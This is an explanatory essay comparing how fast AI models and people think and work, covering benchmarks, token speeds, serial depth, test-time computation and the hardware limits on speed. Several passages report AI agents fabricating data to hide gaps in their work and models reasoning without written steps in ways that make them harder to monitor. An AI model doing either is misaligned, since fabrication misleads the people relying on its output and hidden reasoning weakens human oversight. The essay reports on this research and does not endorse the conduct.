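At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to reach the first word of its answer in Artificial Analysis' tests, enough time for about 9,000 tokens of working notes at 45 tokens a second. It then writes a 500-word answer in another 15 seconds, at over 2,000 words a minute. Including the wait, the answer takes just over three and a half minutes, which averages about 140 words a minute, slower than a person reads aloud. Writing speed is therefore a poor guide to how soon an answer arrives, though very few people could have composed a good answer to a hard question in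 that time.

Models also differ in how much they write to reach a similar result, so a model with faster output can take longer to finish a task. Claude Fable 5.1 writes 62 tokens a second and GPT-6 Astra, at medium effort, writes 46. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scores 50 at its second-highest effort setting and takes 19.2 minutes per task, almost three times as long as Astra, which scores 52 and takes 6.6 minutes. Multiplying speed by time suggests that Fable 5.1 writes about 72,000 tokens per task and Astra about 18,000.

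The same thing happened with coding agents, which write and test software on their own. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the two models tied on its index of coding agents, but Astra cost about 60% as much because it used fewer tokens than any other agent on the list. Tokens aren't a standard unit, even for plain text, because developers divide words into tokens differently.

GPT-5.6 Sol also writes faster than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra finished tasks sooner in simulations that OpenAI ran on a test of computer use. In this test, a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded 72.6% of the time, while Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded 65.7%.

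A better model can therefore finish a task sooner without generating tokens any faster, if it needs fewer of them. Fable 5.2 at low effort scores 54 in five and a half minutes, while Fable 5.1 at maximum effort scored 49 in almost 22. In two months, the time needed to score at least 49 fell by three quarters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise describes the two models as doing better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

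Models take longer at higher effort settings. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach reports that GPT-5.6 Sol needed a total of about 88 hours for a whole test set at high effort and 270 at maximum effort, for a gain of four points. Any estimate of Sol's speed relative to people would therefore be about a third as high at maximum effort as at high effort.

### People and machines on the same work

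Timing people and machines on the same tasks avoids the need to decide what a token is worth. The largest comparison of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), in which professionals from 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The professionals took about 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, was about 90 times as fast, or about four and a half minutes per task.

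The ratio of 90 does not measure the quality of the work. Other professionals compared the results without knowing which came from a person, and they judged GPT-5's to be as good or better only about 39% of the time. The model's time also excludes the work of explaining the task and checking the result.

An academic study from the same year found a much smaller ratio. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of people and AI agents doing the same jobs in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. Their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide gaps. Inventing a number is usually faster than finding it, so part of this ratio may come from skipping work.

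In both studies each side stopped when it thought it had finished. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the AI testing group METR, instead gave human experts and AI agents equal time. It used seven problems in AI engineering, such as making a piece of training code run faster, and included 71 eight-hour attempts by the experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

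The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the people did, but after a while their new attempts were little better than their old ones. So the agents reached a modest score sooner, but given enough time the people did better on average. There were exceptions, such as one agent that wrote a faster GPU program than any of the human experts did. Those agents ran on models from 2024. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, so people would probably now need much longer to overtake the agents.

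Programming contests also give people and AI systems the same time limit. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems, and the best team solved eleven. An OpenAI system solved all twelve within the five hours. Google DeepMind reported that its system solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It was several times faster than strong human teams on the problems it solved quickly, but no speed ratio can be calculated for the remaining two, which it never solved.

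The same gap remains in 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the next-highest score in its comparison. On the other projects, finishing sooner doesn't help the client, who would still have to send the work back or hire somebody.

### Where the time goes

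An agent spends part of its time writing tokens and part of it waiting. Comparing the same model at two speeds makes it possible to estimate how much time goes to each. Cerebras (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol on the Ultrafast service, which runs on Cerebras hardware, with the standard service, using the same weights, precision and reasoning settings. Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast on GDPval tasks and 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, both well below the advertised 14-fold speedup.

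Amdahl's formula gives the share of the work that speeds up. Let *f* be the fraction of the original time that the model spent writing tokens, and suppose that this part became 14 times faster while everything else took as long as before. For the GDPval tasks,

1 / ((1 − f) + f/14) = 5.6

which gives an *f* of about 0.88. Writing took 88% of the time on the standard service, and everything else, such as running code and opening files, took 12%. On the fast service, that same 12% takes up almost two thirds of the time that is left. However quickly the tokens arrived, the tasks would never finish more than about nine times sooner than on the standard service.

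These shares are only estimates, because OpenAI advertises "up to" 14 times the speed and the actual speedup may have been smaller. If tokens came ten times faster, writing them took 91% of the original time, and other work takes up about half of the new, shorter time. If they came six times faster, writing took nearly all of the original time. The exam questions, which need few tools, sped up more than the office tasks, as one would expect from the formula.

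Software tests can take up a larger share of the time. Suppose an agent writes code for ten minutes and then runs tests for five. If it writes 15 times faster, it finishes in five minutes and 40 seconds instead of 15 minutes, so it is only 2.6 times faster overall. The agent can shorten the tests by running fewer of them or spreading them over more computers, but only up to a point.

Experiments further limit how much time a faster agent saves. Researchers at OpenAI often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast mode to let them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. This is plausible when an agent's own reading and writing takes up most of the night. But an eight-hour training run still takes eight hours when the agent that launched it thinks 14 times faster.

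People are the slowest part of many tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens to GPT-5's ratio of 90 when somebody has to check the results. Let *H* be the time a professional needs for the task (404 minutes), *M* the time the model needs (4.5 minutes), *R* the time it takes to review a result (109 minutes) and *w* the chance that the result is good enough (0.39). A professional who tries the model once, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough, spends on average

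M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 246 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional therefore works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Someone who keeps asking the model until a result passes needs 1/*w* attempts on average, so the time is

(M + R)/w = 113.5/0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

and the ratio is 1.39. This assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one, which is generous, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

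Better models raise *w*. If 80% of results were good enough, the ratio for a single try would be about 2.1, and if all of them were, it would be 3.6. It can't go any higher while each review takes 109 minutes. Generating tokens faster makes almost no difference here. Cutting the model's time by a factor of 5.6, as Cerebras did on tasks of this kind, would take less than four minutes off the 360-minute total.

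It is harder to say how long people will keep checking everything. Nobody spends 109 minutes reviewing the work of a colleague with a good record, and companies may eventually treat AI systems the same way, or have one system check another. On tasks where nobody checks, the ratio rises back towards 90, but the mistakes reach whoever uses the result.

### Three days on an open conjecture

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture implying that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system, running an Anthropic model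 that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run.

Seventeen years is about 2,000 times as long as three days, but that isn't a speed ratio, because mathematicians didn't work on the conjecture full time and still hadn't proved it when the seventeen years ended. We don't know how much longer they would have needed.

If the system had followed a single line of thought at 50 tokens a second for 72 hours, it would have written about 13 million tokens, or nearly 10 million words. At Steinhardt's 380 words a minute, a person would need about 430 hours to think that many words, or eleven weeks of full-time work. The real model may have been faster or slower than 50 tokens a second.

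Eleven weeks is a normal time for one mathematician to spend on a problem, and specialists must have collectively spent far longer on this one, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the result. The system may have tried many approaches at once (throughput) or produced an idea that the specialists had missed (quality).

Checking the proof was unusually easy to speed up because the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Legal briefs have no equivalent of Lean, and researchers in many sciences also have to wait for experiments.

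### From about one to several hundred

The best estimate is that today's systems are 10 to 70 times as fast as a professional at office work that would take the professional most of a day. Models that score above 50 in Artificial Analysis' tests mostly take between 5 and 40 minutes per task. Dividing the 404 minutes GDPval gives for a professional by those times yields ratios of about 80 and 10, and the higher ratio has to be lowered to allow for time spent on tools. The two tests use different tasks, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

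Current models don't necessarily have a higher speed ratio than GPT-5 had in 2025. They succeed far more often, but at high effort settings they also think for much longer, which improves their work and lowers the ratio.

Ultrafast service raises the range to roughly 50 to 400 times human speed, if the 5.6-fold gain that Cerebras measured carries over to other models. Nobody has published a comparison that times people and an Ultrafast service on the same tasks. If a professional reviews every result, and each review takes about a quarter of the time a person would need to do the job, the ratio stays between about 1 and 4 at any token speed. Ratios reach the thousands only when the task is simply to produce text and the comparison is with people composing as they type.

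## Does longer reasoning bring serial thought back?

A language model may write thousands of tokens of working notes before it answers. Each token depends on the ones before it, so chips designed for parallel work end up carrying out long sequences of thought.

### How writing adds depth

A single pass through a 100-layer model has a serial depth of only 100 layers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on 100,000 layers in sequence:

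serial depth = layers × tokens written

At 50 tokens a second, this model computes 5,000 layers in sequence each second. Under the hundred-step rule, a brain can fit about 100 neuron firings in a row into the same time, so the model's chain looks 50 times as long. At 750 tokens a second, it would look 750 times as long.

However, a layer is not equivalent to a neuron firing. Each step in either chain includes an enormous amount of parallel work. Nobody knows how many layers match one step in a brain, and the number probably depends on the task.

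Each token also carries little information forward. The network's state at one position might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits in total. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, so 50 tokens a second carry less than 900 bits a second.

When processing a new token, the model can also use earlier tokens' results from the key-value cache, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. Layer 40 can use results from the first 39 layers, but not from layer 90. Only the written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, so any chain of computation longer than 100 layers has to pass through the text.

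This works well when an intermediate result is short. To multiply 347 by 286, a model can write 69,400, then 27,760, then 2,082, and add them to get 99,242. Those few digits are all it needs for the next step. On school maths problems, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion weights often found the right expression without writing any steps, but then got the arithmetic wrong. Written steps mainly helped them calculate. A half-formed idea for a proof is harder to fit into a few tokens.

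### What one pass can't do

Complexity theorists study parallel computation by asking how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial width can solve, using AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets. Polynomial width means the number of gates can grow like a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, but not exponentially. Adding a list of numbers and sorting a list are both in TC0.

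The theorists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in one pass. They later showed that a transformer can exceed this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It can solve any problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of tokens it writes can grow polynomially with the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the extra tokens add little. These results describe what a transformer could do with some choice of weights, which training may not find.

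A problem that falls outside TC0 can still be solvable in practice. Suppose somebody swaps five cups many times and asks where each one ended up. Theorists believe, though they haven't proved it, that no constant-depth circuit can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. But a parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, as it can when adding numbers, and finish 1,000 swaps in ten rounds, which a model with 100 layers has room for.

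*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* is about problems with no such shortcut. It uses a wider class, TC, in which the depth can grow as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, and calls any problem outside TC "inherently serial". By this definition, the cups are a parallel problem. The hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical questions, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

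Sudoku illustrates the difference. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people don't help with a hard one, because each blank depends on the one before. A more formal example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Each step produces a new row, in which a cell's state depends on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules define the system, but it can carry out any computation, so there is probably no general way to find row 10,000 without working through thousands of earlier steps.

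Parallel hardware can in principle avoid working through a chain of steps in order by guessing every intermediate state at once and checking all the links between them simultaneously. But a chain of 40 yes-or-no steps has about a trillion possible sequences, and each additional step doubles the number.

Like the paper's argument about transformers, the hypothesis rests on an unproven assumption (here, that some problems in P lie outside TC) and concerns only the hardest cases. An approximate answer may also be good enough. For example, a planning program can look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, which may be exponential, rather than the order in which it happens.

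The case that mathematical questions need serial computation is weaker than the case for simulation. The argument is that solving a word problem means working through a network of calculations that depend on each other, which is inherently serial when the network can be any size. But real school problems usually have fewer than ten steps, so 100 layers would be deep enough if training could make good use of them.

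### Diffusion models trade depth for speed

Diffusion language models start with blank or scrambled tokens and revise them all together over several passes. A model that fills in 1,000 tokens over 50 passes finalizes an average of 20 per pass, so it needs a twentieth as many passes as a model that writes one token at a time. Each pass takes more arithmetic, but a chip serving one user has idle multipliers that can do it. In 2025 the startup Inception Labs reported more than 1,000 tokens a second from a small diffusion model, Mercury Coder Mini, on H100s.

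A diffusion model writes text with less serial depth than an ordinary model. If both have 100 layers, a diffusion model that writes 1,000 tokens in 50 passes goes through 5,000 layers in sequence, while an ordinary model goes through 100,000. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* includes a theorem that more passes can't make up for this if the network inside the diffusion model is limited to TC0. The whole model can then reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes.

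The proof builds on an earlier result about how quickly diffusion converges. The error after *T* passes shrinks in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the answer, roughly the number of independent ways it can vary. If the answer stays the same size while the question gets longer, *d* doesn't change, and neither does the number of passes needed to reach a given accuracy. Further passes make only small changes to the answer. Since the number of layers is also constant, the total depth of the computation is constant too.

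Experiments are consistent with this. One diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. Models that estimate distances in a photograph did about as well with 5 passes as with 100.

The theorem rules out serial reasoning by a diffusion model only if the network has learned its task well under the usual training objective and the answer's intrinsic dimension doesn't grow with the problem. A model that writes out its working produces longer output for harder problems, so the theorem may not apply to it. Some diffusion models also write in blocks and finish one before starting the next, so each block adds a serial step. But a calculation that needs many short blocks loses much of diffusion's speed advantage. Diffusion should therefore help most with text whose parts don't depend heavily on each other.

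### What longer chains achieved

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

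In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models, along with its model R1. During training, the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from about 16% to 71% on the same exam. Its answers also became much longer, though nobody had told it to write more.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from length, because training also changed what the models wrote. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) varied the length directly, by cutting a model's reasoning short or adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Extra reasoning raised the model's score on the same exam from 50% to 57%, which is only two more problems out of thirty. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also cites their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until the text no longer fit in the model's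 context window. Majority voting among separate attempts used tokens less efficiently, and its accuracy levelled off.

The same paper cites results from Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason to a requested length. On four sets of maths problems, longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting that used the same number of tokens.

### One long attempt or many short ones

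Parallel methods can also improve results. When o1 answered each exam problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 74% to 83%. Voting helps when the right answer recurs and the wrong ones vary. If a model keeps making the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

A reliable check makes parallel attempts much more powerful. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

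1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A vote might miss the few correct attempts, but a program that tests each answer would find one. Real attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

Studies that give both approaches the same number of tokens disagree about which is better. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher when it used those tokens to refine one answer repeatedly than when it voted among separate answers.

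*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite on three sets of maths problems. It tested small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, separate chains of thought gave about 22% higher accuracy than prolonging a single chain by adding "Wait". Prolonging a chain too far sometimes gave worse results than letting it stop normally.

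The difference may come from how much the models had already reasoned. The Qwen3 model normally answers without a long chain of thought, so refining its answer let it do reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. The small R1 models already reasoned at length, and the extra tokens came after they would have stopped. Unlike Aggarwal and Welleck's model, they had not learned to use longer budgets. The first few thousand tokens of reasoning seem to help much more than tokens forced at the end.

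Serial reasoning has a clearer advantage over parallel sampling in long procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether models could carry out a simple task reliably over many turns, such as keeping a running total. At each turn, Google's Gemma 3 12B either reasoned in writing or voted among several immediate answers that used about as many tokens in total. Voting helped only slightly and fell far short of written reasoning. One wrong total makes every later one wrong, and voting can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes at that step.

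A single long chain of reasoning takes more computation than parallel chains with the same total number of tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that attention requires more computation per token as a text grows, so parallel chains can produce more tokens for the same amount of computation. A single chain of 16,000 tokens involves about 128 million comparisons between pairs of tokens, while sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens involve about 8 million in total. Parallel chains also finish sooner. If each chain runs at 50 tokens a second, the single chain takes over five minutes and the sixteen chains, running side by side, take 20 seconds.

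### Extra spending on current models

The most useful recent comparison, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also counts the computation used to choose between answers. It tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks in maths, programming and agent work. In maths and programming, a single attempt could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so the experiment measured what more computation adds after a model has reasoned at length.

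On 60 maths problems, a model could write three answers and then read them and pick one, with a total limit of four times the single-attempt budget. This raised accuracy by about four points on average across the five models. Only two of the models had enough room to critique and revise a long answer within the same limit:

| Model and method | Maths problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
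| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | 77% | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, critique and revise | 80% | $0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best of three | 87% | $0.176 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, one attempt | 52% | $0.048 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, critique and revise | 50% | $0.059 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, best of three | 50% | $0.156 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 95% | $0.103 |

With 60 problems and one trial of each method, a difference of two or three points means little. Revision used much less of its budget than the parallel method did, so the table doesn't show that parallel attempts work better at equal cost. The largest difference is between models. A single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved more problems than the cheaper models did with any method, and it cost less than Flash's best of three.

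In programming, the models could run their code on a few public examples. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more examples gained 31 correct answers in 500 cases and lost none. Writing three programs and asking the model to choose between them did worse than a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues instead used the public examples to choose from the same sets of three, the number of correct answers rose from 376 to 453, because some sets contained a correct program that the model had failed to pick.

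Revision can make a good answer worse. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *d* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only when *p* is below r/(r + d). If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80% and hurts one that starts above. A model with 90% correct at first would lose two and a half points. As models improve, they therefore need to become more careful about changing their minds.

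Agents working with simulated apps had more trouble. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 49% of these tasks without revision, but only 34% when it stopped to review its progress after every two turns. Drafting several plans and choosing one before acting raised its completion rate only slightly, to about 51%. An agent also can't run several attempts and keep the best if the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted a file.

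Teams of agents do better when the work divides easily. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants searching in parallel beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test of research questions. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the test did not give the team and the single agent equal computation. The test suited a team because assistants could look up different facts without waiting for each other. Anthropic found that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel.

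### Doing more without writing

Models are also getting better at solving problems without the written reasoning they used to need. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. For each model, the paper estimates how long people take to do tasks that the model would get right half the time.

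Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 reached questions that take people about three minutes. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning for questions of similar difficulty, which would take half a minute to write at 50 tokens a second. The difficulty models could reach without written reasoning, measured by how long people need, had doubled about every 373 days (with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691). Ward and colleagues compared this with tests of software agents that could reason in writing, where the doubling time was 182 days. They concluded that most progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. However, Claude estimated some of the human times, and models could answer some of the questions partly from memory.

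On this trend, models would have reached about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra passed that in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. The estimate is uncertain mainly because Astra solved nearly all of them. Astra improved clearly on tasks that seem to need several steps in a row, such as puzzles and looking up one item to find the next.

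Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are consistent with this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how the properties that let people oversee models are generally weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the maths results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take longer than about six minutes.

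These results make some very high speed ratios possible. If Astra answers a 30-minute problem in one second, it is 1,800 times as fast as a person on the problems it gets right. The previous comparisons produced ratios in the thousands only for composing text. But a model that succeeds half the time needs its answers checked, and harder problems still require written reasoning.

Part of the explanation is better training on ordinary text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the same correlation.

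Changes to the network's design can help too, according to OpenAI. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which sends its results through the same layers several times before producing a token. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) explains that *k* layers looped *L* times can perform nearly as well as an ordinary network of *k* × *L* layers on some reasoning tasks. Looping adds serial depth without adding weights or written text.

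Looping probably can't account for all of Astra's improvement. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the same article, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models write shorter chains of thought mainly because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that in Ouro, a family of looped models, written reasoning stayed about the same length on most tasks as the number of loops rose, which supports the view that looping doesn't simply replace written reasoning.

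If depth per token has at most doubled, Astra must be getting much more out of each layer. A person has time for about 180,000 neuron firings in a row during a 30-minute problem, while a single pass through a model might go through a few hundred layers. Much of the person's time probably goes into work that doesn't have to be serial, such as trying one approach after another or rereading the question. A wide network can do some of that work in parallel, and can recall patterns that a person would have to work out.

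An experiment with filler tokens, which are meaningless text, shows that extra parallel computation can help on its own. Many recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, solve more maths problems when the prompt contains filler before the answer. The filler gives the model more positions to compute with, but no new results are fed back in as input, so the serial depth stays the same. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

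### Tasks that reward depth and tasks that reward breadth

Depth helps most when each step depends on the exact result of the one before, as in simulating a physical system, running a program by hand or keeping accounts over hundreds of entries. Depth can also matter inside a network. In one experiment that *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites, a network controlling a simulated humanoid did better with eight narrow layers than with four layers 16 times as wide.

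Long chains also need very accurate steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 10,000 almost never does. Longer chains therefore help most when a model can detect its own errors or hand exact calculations to an ordinary program. For example, a model can write a short simulation and run it on a CPU, which performs billions of steps a second, compared with a few thousand for the model.

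Breadth helps most when there are many places to look and a good answer is easy to recognise, as in programming with tests or searching for a proof that Lean can check. Reading a hundred documents is also easy to divide. Without a reliable check, the gains depend on whether voting or a judge can find the right answer, and Yang and colleagues' programming results show how much a poor choice can lose.

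Research usually needs both parallel and serial thought. Mathematicians can try several approaches to a proof at once, but each may take a long argument, and one failed approach often suggests the next.

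## Could machines that think thousands of times faster than people still be built?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the speed argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They wrote that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing, they argued, a machine built from existing hardware could think as well as a person but 10,000 times faster.

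A neuron that fires 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per firing. In that time, a chip running at 1 GHz ticks 10 million times. If the chip needs 1,000 ticks to imitate one firing, it finishes in a microsecond, 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. Current systems do office work roughly 10 to 70 times as fast as a professional, so if this estimate is right, machines could be at least 140 times faster than they are now.

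### Ticks and transistors

Critics objected that 1,000 operations is far too few. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates with four transistors each, so one multiplication involves about 20,000 transistors. A neuron combines signals from a thousand or more synapses, and imitating each synapse takes at least one multiplication. If every transistor counts as an operation, imitating one firing takes at least 20 million operations.

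Defenders answered that the 1,000 operations are sequential steps, and that any number of transistors can work during each one. A multiplication takes about eight ticks. All of a neuron's multiplications can run at once, and adding a thousand products in pairs takes ten rounds. At eight ticks per round, the whole calculation takes about 88 ticks, so 1,000 could be enough even if a neuron does something much more complicated.

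This is the more sensible reading, because only steps in series limit how soon a result can arrive. But it assumes a separate circuit for every synapse, and ordinary AI chips don't work that way. If 7,000 neurons are all connected to each other, they have 49 million connections. At two bytes each, an H100 can read them all in about 30 microseconds, some 340 times faster than a neuron fires. A whole brain's connections might take up 10 to 100 terabytes. Even if one H100 could hold that much, it would need at least three seconds per step, making it at least 300 times slower than the brain. The 10,000-fold claim is therefore plausible for existing transistors, but not for existing computers.

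### Should throughput be the measure?

Erdil had already criticised such comparisons in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the 2024 post in which he estimated 20 milliseconds per token. He thought throughput was a better way to compare brains and machines. He put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the speed of an H100, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. The language models of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a brain's computing capacity would be enough to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

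He suggested instead comparing all the world's AI systems with the eight billion human brains, which together perform about 8 × 10^24 operations a second. If the AI systems together performed orders of magnitude more than that, he thought it would be fair to call their thinking faster than humanity's.

But a brain can't use its capacity to write 10,000 tokens a second, and someone waiting for an answer cares how long it takes. One commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer usually writes, though models at the time could produce little except routine code. He also objected that operations per second describe what happens inside a brain, and that a machine might reach the same answers with far fewer.

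Erdil agreed that AI systems can be faster than people, but not by the factor of ten million estimated from clock rates. He added that speed usually falls as quality rises. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, and a calculator is faster than both, though nobody would say that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. This is a good reason to compare the speeds of people and AI systems only on tasks that both do well. The comparison should still use latency rather than throughput, because running many slow systems at once doesn't finish a long chain of reasoning any sooner.

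### A circuit for every weight

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a design that would run much closer to the speed of its transistors. Each of an H100's 564,000 multipliers has to process many of a model's weights in sequence. If each of the 175 billion weights he assumed for GPT-3.5 had its own multiplier, every weight could stay in place and be used without delay. He calculated that this would take 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 contains, and that the machine could run about a million times faster than a brain.

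That much silicon would cover about 250 square metres, nearly the area of a tennis court. At $30,000 per H100, it would cost about $9 billion. The estimate is crude because a multiplier for one fixed weight can be much simpler than a general one.

Erdil replied that the speed of light would slow such a machine down. He imagined a brain-scale version with 10^15 multipliers, which would cover about two square kilometres. A signal needs more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the whole machine could complete at most about 300,000 cycles a second. That is 300 times the rate of a neuron firing 1,000 times a second, but far short of a millionfold speedup.

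The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. He would use about 10,000 chips, each with its own fast clock. Each group of chips would handle one layer and pass its results on through optical links. Erdil pointed out that this hardly changes the time per token, because the signals still have to cover the distance. But the distance matters much less for a machine the size of a tennis court.

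### How short the chain could be

Another commenter on Erdil's post applied the same reasoning to whole matrices. With enough circuits, multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes only about log₂ *N* steps in series. The commenter thought physics probably allows human-level thought to run a million times faster, though only as a long-term project.

GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, makes a useful test. It has 96 layers, and each matrix multiplication adds up about 12,000 products or more. Suppose each layer does four multiplications in sequence, and each of those takes one tick for the products and 14 for the sums. Then

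96 × 4 × 15 = 5,760 ticks per token

or 3.3 microseconds at the H100's clock rate. If the tennis court of silicon is divided among the layers, each layer gets a square about 1.6 metres across. Light crosses it in 5.4 nanoseconds, so four crossings per layer add about 2.1 microseconds. The total is 5.4 microseconds per token, or roughly 185,000 tokens a second.

This is about 3,700 times the usual 50 tokens a second, and 22,000 times Steinhardt's figure for the speed of human thought. A real machine would be slower, because the calculation leaves out attention and the time signals take to move on and off chips, and additions often take several ticks. Even at a tenth of this speed, it would write 18,500 tokens a second. A speed ratio in the thousands therefore seems physically possible for a large language model, but a ratio of a million doesn't, at least with a design like this one.

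### Is the brain already efficient?

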